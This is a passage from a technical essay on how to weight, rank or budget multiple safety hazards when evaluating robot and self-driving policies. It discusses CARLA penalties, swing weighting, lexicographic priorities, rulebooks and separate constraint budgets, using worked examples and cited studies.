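The unpublished weights probably don't explain this ranking, because the four outcome rates, which don't use the weights, also put OpenVLA-oft first and ACT last. Of ACT's failures, 54% were unsafe, compared with 29% of OpenVLA-oft's, so inactivity didn't make the weaker policies safer. In further tests, tighter layouts and degraded camera images reduced safety much more than ordinary rewording of instructions, though ambiguous or adversarial instructions also reduced it greatly.

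The SASR figures are harder to explain. ACT's safe successes kept 60% of their credit on average (0.12 out of 0.20), which requires an average cost of at least $-\ln 0.60 = 0.51$ per step in those episodes. But its average cost over all episodes, including those with violations, was 0.39, and rounding can't account for the difference. Either ACT had a higher cost per step in its safe successes than in its other episodes, or the table normalises $CC$ differently from the formula.

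### The safety Q-score for household tasks

A score can contain severity weights without any visible coefficient. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, modified the Q-score of BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household tasks. The original score is the share of a task's $N$ sub-goals that hold at the end of a run. Their safety Q-score is

$$sQ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, p_i\, h_i,$$

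where all three factors are 0 or 1. The factor $g_i$ is 1 if sub-goal $i$ holds, $p_i$ is 0 if an object that should stand upright is tilted by more than 30°, and $h_i$ is 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled a critical object, such as a plate or a toaster. In their example, a robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close it. It puts all three inside but drops the mixer on the way and leaves the cabinet open. The Q-score is 0.75 and the safety Q-score is 0.50.

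Dropping the mixer therefore lowers the score as much as never putting it away. The reduction is a quarter of the score here, but it would be only a sixth in a task with six sub-goals. A second drop has no further effect, and a drop has no effect at all if the sub-goal fails anyway. On the bacon-cooking task, a policy called Comet averaged 4.8 violations involving target objects, yet its score was 0.057 with or without the safety factors. Rasouli and colleagues therefore report violation counts beside the scores. Across 20 tasks, the safety factors lowered Comet's average score from 0.192 to 0.173 and that of another policy, RLC, from 0.256 to 0.239.

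An extended version adds a sub-goal for each supporting object, such as a chopping board or table. The robot meets this sub-goal if it doesn't drop the object or move it more than 10 cm, so it gets credit for doing nothing. RLC achieved none of the original sub-goals when cooking cabbage but scored 0.389 for the objects it left in place. A robot that never moved would have scored at least 0.556.

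### CARLA's driving penalties

The leaderboard for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, multiplies the percentage of a route that a car completes by a penalty for its infractions. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each collision with a pedestrian multiplied the score by 0.50 and each collision with another vehicle by 0.60. Three pedestrian collisions left 12.5% of the score and four vehicle collisions left 13.0%, so hitting three pedestrians lowered the score about as much as hitting four vehicles, a rate few people would accept if asked directly.

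CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* kept the repeated multiplication, which had an unintended effect. As CARLA explains, a car could score better by stopping early than by driving on and risking more penalties. The organisers therefore changed the formula in version 2.1, which has applied since March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the penalty as

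$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is a coefficient that reflects their severity.

Suppose a car commits infractions at a steady rate. Under the old formula, its score after a fraction $R$ of the route was proportional to $R e^{-kR}$, where $k$ depends on the infraction rate and the coefficients. The score peaked at $R = 1/k$, so a car with $k = 4$ scored highest by stopping a quarter of the way along. Under the new formula, the score is proportional to $R/(1 + kR)$, which keeps rising with $R$.

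The new formula removes the reason to stop early, but only when infractions are spread fairly evenly along the route. A car that drives the first half cleanly and would hit two vehicles in the second half scores about 43 points if it finishes and 50 if it stops halfway. These scores use an illustrative coefficient of 2/3, which makes a single vehicle collision multiply the score by 0.6, as before.

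### Asking for trade-offs

An evaluator can make judged weights easier to defend by asking people to compare concrete violations and recording their answers. The evaluator has to define the unit first, because a weight of 100 for a collision could apply to each control step, each separate blow or each episode that contains one. In Fan and colleagues' data, excessive force typically lasted one step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365. If the judges meant 100 per blow but the software applies the weight per step, a typical blow would add 100 to the total on LIBERO and 400 on RoboCasa-365.

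The questions should describe events that the judges can picture, such as whether one 260 N blow to a cupboard is worse than 50 steps with a joint 0.02 rad past its soft limit. "How much worse is a collision than an overshoot?" is too vague, because a collision could mean a scuffed cupboard or a broken wrist. If the judge says the blow is worse than 50 steps, the evaluator asks about 200, then perhaps 120, until the judge finds the two about equally bad, and uses that number of steps as the exchange rate.

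Two exchange rates are enough to set weights for three hazards, so a third question can test whether the judge is consistent. Suppose a judge considers one blow as bad as 30 steps of zone entry, and one step of zone entry as bad as five steps of overshoot. One blow should then be as bad as 150 steps of overshoot. If the judge's direct answer is 600, the evaluator should point out the conflict and ask which answer to revise. A judge who can't decide may not have a stable exchange rate, and the evaluator should report that.

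Different judges will give different answers. Suppose three of them equate one collision step with 50, 100 and 800 overshoot steps. The arithmetic mean is 317. If the evaluator had instead asked how many collision steps equal one overshoot step, the answers would have been 1/50, 1/100 and 1/800, and their mean implies 96 overshoot steps per collision step. The geometric mean gives 159 for either question, so it suits ratios better. Any average hides the disagreement, so the evaluator should also report the range from 50 to 800.

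El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, had four organisations rank possible losses from electric air taxis. The regulator, an air traffic service, an aircraft operator and a landing-site company each proposed a ranking, then agreed on a single list in workshops. Their agreement gives the list some authority, but the final scores don't show how much their original rankings differed.

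In a later step, experts scored each unsafe action on several criteria, and a program randomly varied the scores by up to 10% in 1,000 simulations. This tests whether small errors in the scores would change the ranking, but it can't replace scores from more experts. The study's confidence interval for an action's average rank narrows as the number of simulations grows, so running more simulations would make the ranking look more certain without adding any expert opinions.

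### Swing weighting

People who rate the importance of a hazard in general often forget to consider how much of it is at stake. Swing weighting includes these amounts in the question. For policies A, B and C, the evaluator asks a judge to imagine a policy with the worst figure in the data on every hazard: 400 steps of overshoot, 150 steps of zone entry and 8 steps of collision. The judge then chooses which of these figures to improve first to the best in the data.

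Suppose the judge chooses the swing in collisions, from 8 steps to 1, which gets 100 points. The judge then rates the other swings against it, giving 60 points to zone entry and 20 to overshoot. Dividing each swing's points by its size gives the weight per step.

| Hazard | Swing in steps | Points | Points per step | Weight relative to overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 400 to 10 | 20 | 0.051 | 1 |
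| Zone entry | 150 to 10 | 60 | 0.43 | 8.4 |
| Collision | 8 to 1 | 100 | 14.3 | 279 |

With these weights, the totals are about 762 for A, 1,831 for B and 2,406 for C, so A looks safest. If the evaluator took the same answers from the same judge but skipped the division, using the points themselves as weights per step in the ratio 1:3:5, the totals would be 435, 480 and 110, and C would look safest.

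The points apply only to the ranges in the question. If the evaluator later adds a policy with 40 collision steps, the collision swing becomes much larger and the judge has to rate it again. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the ranges before testing, for example from zero to a level everyone agrees is unacceptable.

El Badaoui and colleagues rescale every criterion so that the lowest score in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then add the results with equal weight. In one of their examples, criticality runs from 2 to 3 and detectability from 1 to 3, so a one-point difference in criticality counts twice as much as one in detectability, although no judge chose that ratio.

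### Severity labels used as numbers

Severity labels are still ordinal when numbered 1, 2 and 3, so multiplying or adding the numbers can give misleading results.

In their air-taxi study, El Badaoui and colleagues ranked 20 kinds of loss from 1 to 20, with total loss of life at 20 and minor material damage, costing up to a quarter of the aircraft's value, at 5. They also ranked the six parties who make decisions, from 1 for the aircraft's commander to 6 for the regulator, and multiplied the two ranks. An action by the commander that could kill everyone therefore scores 20, while an action by the regulator that could cause minor material damage scores 30. If total loss of life were numbered 100 instead of 20, the order of losses would be the same, but the commander's action would score 100, well above the regulator's 30.

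The regulator has a higher number because its decisions can affect many operators at once, and the experts' separate scores also influence the final priority. But the ranks don't measure how many more people a regulator's decision affects, so the product can't properly balance that reach against the severity of a loss.

Risk priority numbers, common in engineering reviews of possible failures, have the same weakness. Reviewers typically score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, each from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores. A failure with the highest severity, the lowest frequency and a detection score of 5 gets $10 \times 1 \times 5 = 50$. A much milder failure with scores of 3, 6 and 3 gets $3 \times 6 \times 3 = 54$ and so takes priority.

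A risk matrix is a table with likelihood categories on one side, severity categories on the other and a risk rating in each cell. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that its ratings can be worse than random when frequent events tend to be mild and rare events severe. Suppose a matrix separates likelihoods at 10% and puts all losses between $100,000 and $1 million in one category. It would rate an 11% chance of losing $120,000 above a 9% chance of losing $900,000, although the expected losses are $13,200 and $81,000 respectively.

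Supporters value risk matrices because they are easy to understand, start useful discussions and make priorities more consistent. Those are good reasons to use a matrix in a meeting, but they don't justify using the number in one of its cells as a severity weight.

### Unlimited compensation

Weights set by judgement, like prices for injury, let enough of a lesser hazard outweigh a greater one. If collision is weighted 100 to 1 against overshoot, one step of collision counts for less than 101 steps of overshoot, or about five seconds at 20 steps a second. A policy could therefore improve its score by hitting a cupboard once to avoid five seconds of slight overshoot. A larger weight only raises the amount of overshoot needed to outweigh a collision. At 10 million to 1, about 139 hours of continuous overshoot would equal one step of collision, and a fleet of robots could reach that total in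 a day.

Capping the cost of the lesser hazard helps only within a single episode. If the overshoot cost is capped at 50 per episode, it can't outweigh a collision in any one episode, but it can reach 150 over three.

Whether this is a fault depends on the hazards. Joint wear and a dented cupboard both lead to repair bills, and enough wear costs more to repair than a dent. Many people would reject the same trade if the collision injured someone, however heavily the injury was weighted. They may prefer a priority order, in which overshoot matters only when policies tie on injuries.

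Defenders of weights reply that any choice between policies implies a weighting, even if nobody states it. Suppose a developer releases policy C instead of policy A. C spends 390 fewer steps in overshoot, but 10 more in forbidden zones and 7 more in collision. If weighted violations are summed and forbidden-zone steps have any positive weight, C is safer only if a step of collision is less bad than $390/7 \approx 56$ steps of overshoot. If the developer had stated that figure, colleagues could have challenged it before the release.

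This is a strong argument for stating weights, but a weaker one for adding violations together. Choosing A over C is consistent with any collision weight above 56, but also with the view that no amount of overshoot is as bad as a collision.

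## Ranking hazards when no exchange rate is accepted

Some evaluators won't say how many steps of overshoot are as bad as one collision. They may think the two hazards can't be compared or that one always outranks the other, or they may be unsure. They can still rank some policies, but which ranking makes sense depends on why they won't set an exchange rate. Philosophers have debated the same problem for decades, mostly using careers and works of art as examples.

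### The small-improvement argument

*Incommensurable Values*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Andersson and Hsieh revised in 2025, describes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. The two don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong.

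The same reasoning applies to policies A and C. Policy A has 400 steps of overshoot, 10 of zone entry and 1 of collision, while C has 10, 20 and 8. Suppose a judge thinks neither is safer. The evaluator then describes A+, which is identical to A except that it has 390 steps of overshoot. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Neither A nor C is safer than the other.
2. A+ is safer than A.
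3. A+ is not safer than C.
4. Therefore A and C are not equally safe, because anything safer than A would then be safer than C.

If the premises are true, A is neither safer than C, nor less safe, nor exactly as safe. The encyclopedia entry calls such pairs incommensurable, which is a stronger claim than saying they lack a common unit.

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, uses the weaker sense of incommensurability and argues that things without a common unit can still be ranked, sometimes with an imprecise unit that gives a rough range instead of a number. Suppose the judge will say only that a step of collision is as bad as somewhere between 50 and 800 steps of overshoot, and that a step of zone entry is as bad as one step of overshoot. B is then safer than C because its total is lower at every rate in the range. A and C can't be ranked, because C has the lower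 total at a rate of 50 (430 against 460) and A has the lower total at 800 (1,210 against 6,430). The small improvement in A+ doesn't change this, since its total at a rate of 50 is 450, still higher than C's. A would be safer than C at every rate in the range only if its overshoot fell below 370 steps.

Chang also argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Applied to the policies, her argument starts with a version of C that has enough added collisions to be clearly less safe than A. She holds that a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so A must still be comparable with C after the added collisions are removed one at a time. This reasoning is open to doubt, because a similar argument would show that nobody goes bald by losing one hair at a time.

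Other philosophers reply that the judge is merely uncertain. One of the two policies may be safer, and the judge may not know which. Or "safer than" may be vague, like "bald", with borderline cases that more information would not resolve. Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument* that the small-improvement argument can't distinguish this kind of vagueness from true incomparability. The objection is strong for robot hazards, since a judge with a vague exchange rate would give exactly the answers in the example.

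The right response depends on why the judge can't rank the two policies. If the judge lacks knowledge, repair records and injury data should narrow the range of exchange rates. If "safer" is vague, some of that range will remain however much data is collected, so someone has to choose a rate or leave the pair unranked. If the policies are on a par, an evaluator can reasonably choose either.

That freedom is risky when a developer releases one policy after another. Suppose the developer replaces C with A because A isn't clearly less safe, and later replaces A with a version of C that has 20 steps of overshoot instead of 10. That version isn't clearly less safe than A, so each change passes the test, but the final policy is plainly less safe than the first. The philosopher John Broome suggests that choosing one option over another is also a decision against anything worse than the rejected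 option. A developer can apply this by comparing each new policy with every earlier release, not only the latest.

### Dominance

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every hazard and better on at least one. This comparison needs no exchange rate, and any set of positive weights produces the same ranking. For example, the original C dominates the modified version above, which has more overshoot and the same figures for everything else.

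None of the three invented policies dominates another, because in every pair each policy does better on at least one hazard.

Dominance settles fewer comparisons as the number of hazards grows. If hazards were independent and ties never happened, one of two similar policies would dominate the other in a quarter of comparisons with three hazards, but in fewer than 1% with eight. Real hazards often rise and fall together, so dominance should be more common in practice. Even so, it is best used to remove clearly inferior policies before a harder comparison.

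### Priority orders

Refusing to set an exchange rate doesn't by itself put one hazard above another. Raz thought people who properly value companionship refuse to compare it with money, but he did not conclude that companionship is worth more than any sum. The philosopher James Griffin used "trumping" for the stronger claim that any amount of one value outweighs every amount of another.

An evaluator who accepts no exchange rate between hazards can rank them in a priority order, compare policies on the first hazard, and look at the next only if the policies tie. This is also called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words by their first letter, then their second, and so on. If collisions rank first, policy A wins with 1 step of collision, ahead of B with 2 and C with 8. Because no policies tie on collisions, zone entry and overshoot don't affect the result, and A would still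 win with 400,000 steps of overshoot.

A also ranks first when zone entry has top priority, and C ranks first when overshoot does. B can't rank first under any strict order of these three hazards because it isn't best on any of them. Yet B has the lowest weighted total with the 1:1:100 weights derived earlier for a quiet workplace. A strict priority order therefore rules out compromise policies that are good on every hazard but best on none.

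### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues described a more flexible system that they used at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule gives a number for how badly a possible outcome breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. The rules can have different units. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority but may leave some pairs unordered.

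An outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule $r$ that $x$ breaks more badly, there is a higher-priority rule $r'$ that $x$ breaks less badly:

$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

If the rules form a single ranked list, this gives an ordinary priority order. If no rule has priority over another, it gives dominance.

In one example of a rulebook, a car finds an obstacle in its lane. It can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary by a shorter or longer path. Avoiding blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle lie between them, and neither has priority over the other. Stopping is then the worst option, and the shorter path across the boundary beats the longer one. But the rulebook doesn't rank squeezing past against crossing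 the boundary. A developer can rank them by giving either lane keeping or clearance priority over the other, which keeps every existing strict preference.

A partial order of hazards can be enough to choose a policy. Suppose an evaluator ranks both collision and zone entry as worse than overshoot but won't rank them against each other. Policy A does best on both, so it ranks above B and C despite its overshoot, and the evaluator can recommend it. B and C remain unranked because B has fewer collisions and C has less zone entry.

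A priority can also make a physical outcome worse. Censi and colleagues simulated a car that could not avoid hitting one of two oncoming vehicles. When all collisions counted alike, the planned path swerved into the opposite lane, which left more distance for braking and lowered the impact speed. When avoiding at-fault collisions had priority, the car stayed in its lane and the impact was faster. Someone who cares mainly about injuries could reasonably prefer the first plan.

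Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production code and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, in a dozen priority groups. Later driving research has kept this structure. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks a collision rule first, a ban on overtaking second and a traffic-efficiency rule third. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, groups its rules and swaps group priorities to match people's preferences between recorded trajectories. It also allows different orders for different vehicles, so an ambulance on duty may put progress above road rules.

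### Training and steering with priorities

In lexicographic reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error to do as well as possible on its first objective, and then as well as possible on the second without doing worse on the first. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed two families of methods for this in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one, the program estimates how well each action serves each objective, keeps the actions within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the best on the first objective, then filters the remaining actions on the second, and so on.

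Unlike training with a cost budget, this doesn't require the developer to know in advance what level of safety is achievable. The developer still has to choose the tolerance $\tau$ carefully. Skalse and colleagues proved that the loss on the first objective is eventually at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that sets how much later steps count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 per decision can therefore add up to a loss of 1 over a run, which could be a whole collision.

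In Skalse and colleagues' experiments on a grid with unsafe squares, two of their methods were about as safe as two standard constrained methods and earned more reward. A third was the safest of all but earned no reward. At a simulated road junction with dense traffic, cars trained with any of the tested methods collided about as often as a car acting at random, but they still got better at reaching their destination. The researchers call this failing gracefully. Safety evaluators therefore can't assume that a policy is safe because its training put safety first.

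In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to learning from recorded data, where the robot can't experiment. Their method minimises one or more safety costs in order of priority, then maximises reward. They report fewer violations and better task performance than constrained baselines on robot and driving tasks. In the single-cost version, the reward stage includes a penalty on cost so that maximising reward doesn't undo the policy's safety training. The penalty grows stronger when the cost exceeds a budget, so in practice the method still uses a finite coefficient.

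Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, applied priorities to robot policies without retraining them. The policy proposes several motions, and the method adjusts each one before choosing between them. If $g$ is the higher-priority cost and $f$ the lower, the method moves each proposal a small distance against the direction

$$d = \nabla f + \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(\frac{\phi - \langle \nabla f, \nabla g\rangle}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},\, 0\right).$$

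The gradients $\nabla f$ and $\nabla g$ point in the directions in which each cost rises fastest, and $\phi$ is the required rate of decrease in $g$. If reducing $f$ already lowers $g$ enough, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise $\lambda$ is just large enough to meet the requirement. It acts as an exchange rate that the program recalculates for each situation.

They tested this on a simulated delivery robot that had to avoid steps it couldn't climb and, as a lower priority, keep off lawns. The table gives averages over three repeats of 60 episodes. The weighted-sum row covers the best three of the 12 settings tried.

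| Method | Goals reached | Distance on lawn | Episodes with no lawn contact | Failures at impassable steps | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 17.3 | 12.0 | 27.2 m |
| Weighted sum | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 m | 22.3–23.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 m |
| Priority order | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 49.3 | 2.0 | 36.9 m |

The priority method did better on both costs, but the robot drove about 9 m further per episode. In three of its 180 episodes, the method steered the robot into a low-cost area that turned out to be a dead end, so following the priorities at each moment didn't guarantee a good run.

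On LIBERO, a tuned weighted sum did as well as the priority method. Jia and How attribute the difference from the delivery results to the range of the costs. Delivery routes varied from 9 to 66 m, so a weight that kept the right order on a short route could fail on a long one, while arm movements varied much less. In a further test with fixed obstacles, both methods reached the same best performance, but the weighted sum did so only in a narrow range of weights. Priorities therefore seem most useful when the size of the lower-priority costs is hard to predict.

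### Problems with strict priority

Suppose one policy has a single collision in a million episodes and no overshoot. Another has no collisions but overshoots a joint limit at every step, which adds up to a billion steps of overshoot if each episode has 1,000 steps. If we rank policies by collisions first, the second counts as safer. This might be acceptable if the collision killed someone, but hardly if it scuffed a cupboard. The wear from so much overshoot could also cause accidents later, which the test wouldn't record.

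Sampling noise causes trouble much sooner. A beats B by one collision in 100 episodes, but if both policies had a true collision rate of 1.5%, chance alone would make their counts differ, and so decide the ranking, in about three tests out of four. A policy with a true rate of 2% would beat one with a true rate of 1% in about 18% of such tests. Telling those two rates apart reliably takes roughly 2,300 episodes per policy. The gap between A and C is better evidence, because if their true rates were equal, nine collisions would split as unevenly as 8 to 1 only about 3.5% of the time.

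Longer tests reduce the noise but make exact ties rarer, so lower-ranked hazards affect the comparison less often.

### When finite weights can reproduce a priority order

If the lower-priority cost has no upper limit, no finite weights can reproduce a strict priority order, because enough overshoot will outweigh a collision at any exchange rate.

Weights do work if every cost is a whole number with a known maximum. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the step counts in order of priority, and let $M_i$ be the largest possible value of $x_i$. Set the lowest weight to 1 and each higher weight to

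$$w_i = 1 + \sum_{j>i} w_j M_j.$$

One step of hazard $i$ then adds more to the total than all the hazards below it can add together. Similarly, a three-digit number with a larger hundreds digit is larger whatever its tens and units are, because those add at most 99.

For 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, each hazard can occur on at most 100,000 steps. The weights are 1 for overshoot, 100,001 for zone entry and 10,000,200,001 for collision. If the evaluator runs more episodes, these maximums increase, so the weights must too. With many hazards, the totals soon exceed the roughly 16 digits that ordinary software stores accurately, so small differences are lost. Comparing the hazards one after another is simpler and avoids this problem.

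Counting in whole steps is essential. If the top cost is a continuous depth, then however large the fixed weight, two policies can differ by too little for that cost to outweigh the lower hazards. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, faced this problem in a driving controller with four tiers of rules: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The weights ranged from $10^8$ for safety to 1 for efficiency, and the controller squared each violation before weighting it, so going 0.1 mm too far over the road edge incurred the same penalty as being 1 m too close to another vehicle under the efficiency rule. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore claim only a bias towards the higher tiers, not a guarantee. They chose a single weighted problem because the controller has to replan ten times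 a second and solving the tiers one at a time would have taken longer.

### Tolerance bands, thresholds and tiers

A tolerance band treats small differences as ties. If the evaluator keeps every policy within one collision of the best, A and B remain and C is eliminated. The evaluator then compares A and B on the next hazard. A wins if that hazard is zone entry, and B wins if it is overshoot. A sensible band is at least as wide as the sampling noise. Jia and How use bands to choose between proposed motions, with each band in the unit of its cost.

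Bands can produce inconsistent rankings, as three more invented policies show.

| Policy | Collisions | Overshoot steps |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 300 |
| Y | 2 | 200 |
| Z | 3 | 100 |

Suppose policies X, Y and Z have 1, 2 and 3 collisions, and a difference of one collision counts as a tie. In pairwise comparisons, Y beats X and Z beats Y on overshoot, but X beats Z on collisions, so there is no winner. Measuring the tie band from the best policy in the group, as Jia and How do, eliminates Z, and Y then beats X on overshoot. But removing X, a losing policy, changes the winner from Y to Z. The lowest remaining count is then 2, so Z falls within the band and beats Y on overshoot.

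A fixed threshold avoids both problems. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, subtracts a threshold from the risk under each rule and counts only the excess:

$$r_{\text{risk}} = \max(\rho - \gamma,\, 0),$$

where $\rho$ is the risk and $\gamma$ the threshold. All risks below the threshold count as equal, which lets lower-priority rules matter. Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting comparisons can't form a cycle. The price is a sharp boundary. With a threshold of two collisions per 100 episodes, one and two count as equal, but three is worse than two whatever happens on the lower hazards.

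The threshold for what counts as acceptable can change which action ranks first, even when the priorities stay fixed. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car approaches pedestrians on a pavement. It can keep its speed, slow down gently, brake hard or move 1 m out of its lane. Avoiding collisions has the highest priority, followed by lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort. If a 0.1% chance of collision is acceptable, keeping speed ranks first. If it isn't, moving over ranks first when a 1 m deviation is acceptable, and hard braking does otherwise. Gentle slowing ranks first if the evaluator uses the worst possible impact and sets the threshold between the worst cases for slowing and for keeping speed. But slowing has the highest expected collision risk of the four, because some pedestrians take it as a signal to cross.

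Severity tiers combine priorities with weights. Hazards within a tier have exchange rates, but nothing in a lower tier can compensate for a worse result in a higher one. Censi and colleagues let a developer combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum with positive weights. An evaluator of A, B and C could put danger to people in the upper tier, measured by zone entry, and damage to property in the lower tier, measured by overshoot and collisions with objects. With a threshold of 20 steps of zone entry per 100 episodes, A and C tie in the upper tier and B drops out. If a step of collision counts as much as 100 steps of overshoot, A has the lower weighted total, 500 against 810 for C. If it counts as much as 50, C has the lower total, 410 against 450 for A.

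The evaluator now needs an exchange rate only between two kinds of repair bill, which is much easier to defend than a price for an injury. The hardest judgement is then which tier each hazard belongs in. If every contact with a person belongs in the upper tier, a light touch on a sleeve counts as worse than a destroyed laptop. If only injuries belong there, the evaluator needs a force or pressure limit to separate them from harmless contact. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators should set safety and liability priorities after public debate, rather than engineers choosing them alone.

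## Reporting each constraint separately

An evaluator who accepts neither an exchange rate nor a priority order can keep the hazards apart. A vector report gives one figure for each constraint and no total. The matching decision rule sets one budget per constraint, and a policy passes only if it meets all of them:

$$\bar{C}_i \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, k,$$

where $\bar{C}_i$ is the average cumulative cost for constraint $i$ and $d_i$ is its budget, as in a constrained Markov decision process with several costs.

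### A summed budget and separate budgets

The table applies the budgets used earlier for the three invented policies. It gives the average number of steps in violation per episode.

| Policy | Overshoot (budget 2) | Zone entry (budget 1) | Collision (budget 0.05) | Sum (budget 3.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 4.11 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.02 | 1.72 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

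As before, every policy exceeds one of its separate budgets. An evaluator who merged the budgets into a single limit of 3.05 would fail A and pass the other two. C's total collision steps over the 100 episodes could rise from 8 to 275 before it failed.

The summed budget also allows less overshoot to offset more collisions. Suppose A's developer retrains it, and the new version has 200 fewer steps of overshoot but 50 more steps of collision. Its total falls from 4.11 to 2.61, so it now passes. Under separate budgets, it would just meet the overshoot limit but fail on collisions, because its collision figure of 0.51 is ten times the budget.

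### Budgets as judgements of severity

Separate budgets remove the exchange rate between hazards, but evaluators still have to judge how serious each hazard is when they set the budgets, for example by allowing 40 times as many steps of overshoot as of collision. They also have to judge where to set the thresholds that determine when a step counts as a violation.

Anyone who sets the budgets after seeing the results can choose the winner. A looser collision budget made C the only policy that passed. Raising the overshoot budget to 4 does the same for A, and raising the zone budget to 1.5 does it for B. An evaluator should fix the budgets before testing and give a reason for each one.

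Setting the same limit for every cost isn't neutral either. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) defines a separate yes-or-no cost for each risk but applies the same limit to all of them. If one cost covers touching a kerb and another covers hitting a pedestrian, that limit allows both equally often.

Zhou and colleagues argue that it is hard to choose weights for a sum of costs without some constraints overshadowing others, so they keep the costs separate. Their training rule still multiplies a weight for each risk by an estimate of how likely the robot is to encounter that risk. Training can therefore involve weights even when the problem has separate constraints, but an evaluator doesn't need them to check the finished policy.

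### Splitting Safety-Gymnasium's total

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested separate budgets in Safety-Gymnasium, whose standard total merges several kinds of cost. Their method trains a policy that takes its budgets as inputs, so a user can change them without retraining. The method penalises only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget. The multi-constraint version has a separate penalty multiplier and cost prediction for each component. They trained it with five random seeds and ran 1,000 evaluation episodes per seed for each budget setting.

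In the CarButton2 task, a simulated car has to press the correct button and avoid wrong buttons, moving gremlins and hazard circles. The first column lists their budgets in that order. Return measures success at the task.

| Budgets | Button cost | Gremlin cost | Hazard cost | Benchmark total | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.80 | 1.73 | 1.63 | 5.07 | −0.23 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 5.55 | 2.18 | 1.94 | 9.38 | 2.25 |
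| 0, 25, 0 | 1.43 | 7.08 | 2.06 | 10.51 | 2.76 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 0.94 | 1.65 | 4.24 | 6.78 | 1.57 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 6.27 | 5.81 | 5.34 | 16.86 | 5.64 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 13.56 | 12.06 | 11.33 | 35.93 | 7.34 |

Raising one budget mostly raised the matching cost, so the policy could control the hazards separately. But every cost stayed above zero when its budget was zero, so the policy did not always stay within budget.

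With all three budgets set to 25, the policy's cost on each component averaged about half its budget, but its total cost of 35.93 was well above the benchmark's limit of 25. This can happen because three budgets of 25 allow a combined cost of up to 75. Separate budgets guarantee a limit on the total only if they add up to no more than that limit.

Almost equal total costs can come from different behavior, as in the CarGoal2 task, where a car drives to a goal among hazard circles and vases. With a budget of 25 for hazards and zero for the two vase costs, the total was 7.40, with a hazard cost of 5.89 and a vase-velocity cost of 1.52. With a budget of 25 for vase velocity and zero for the rest, the total was 7.53, with a hazard cost of 2.36 and a vase-velocity cost of 5.16. The car spent more time in the circles under the first setting and knocked the vases about more under the second.

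The budgets also interacted. A budget of 25 for both hazards and vase velocity gave a return of 13.30, compared with 2.36 and 6.58 when only one of them had that budget. Raising only the vase-contact budget barely changed vase contact (0.38 instead of 0.34), which was already rare.

Separate budgets did not make the car noticeably worse at its tasks. With a budget of 15 for each component, its return on CarButton2 was 5.64 at a total cost of 16.86, compared with 4.7 at a cost of 16 under a single budget on the total. On CarGoal2, separate budgets gave a return of 14.15 at a cost of 12.45, and the single budget gave 12.5 at 17.2. On CarPush2, where the car pushes a box past hazards and pillars, separate budgets gave about the same return (5.16 against 5.3) at a lower cost (9.42 against 12.4). These results don't suggest that separate constraints greatly reduce performance, though three tasks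 are a small sample.

### Budget vectors during a run

A robot can also keep track of its budgets while it acts. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, add the remaining budget $\delta$ to the state that the policy observes. From recorded data, their method estimates $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It permits the action only if

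$$Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta.$$

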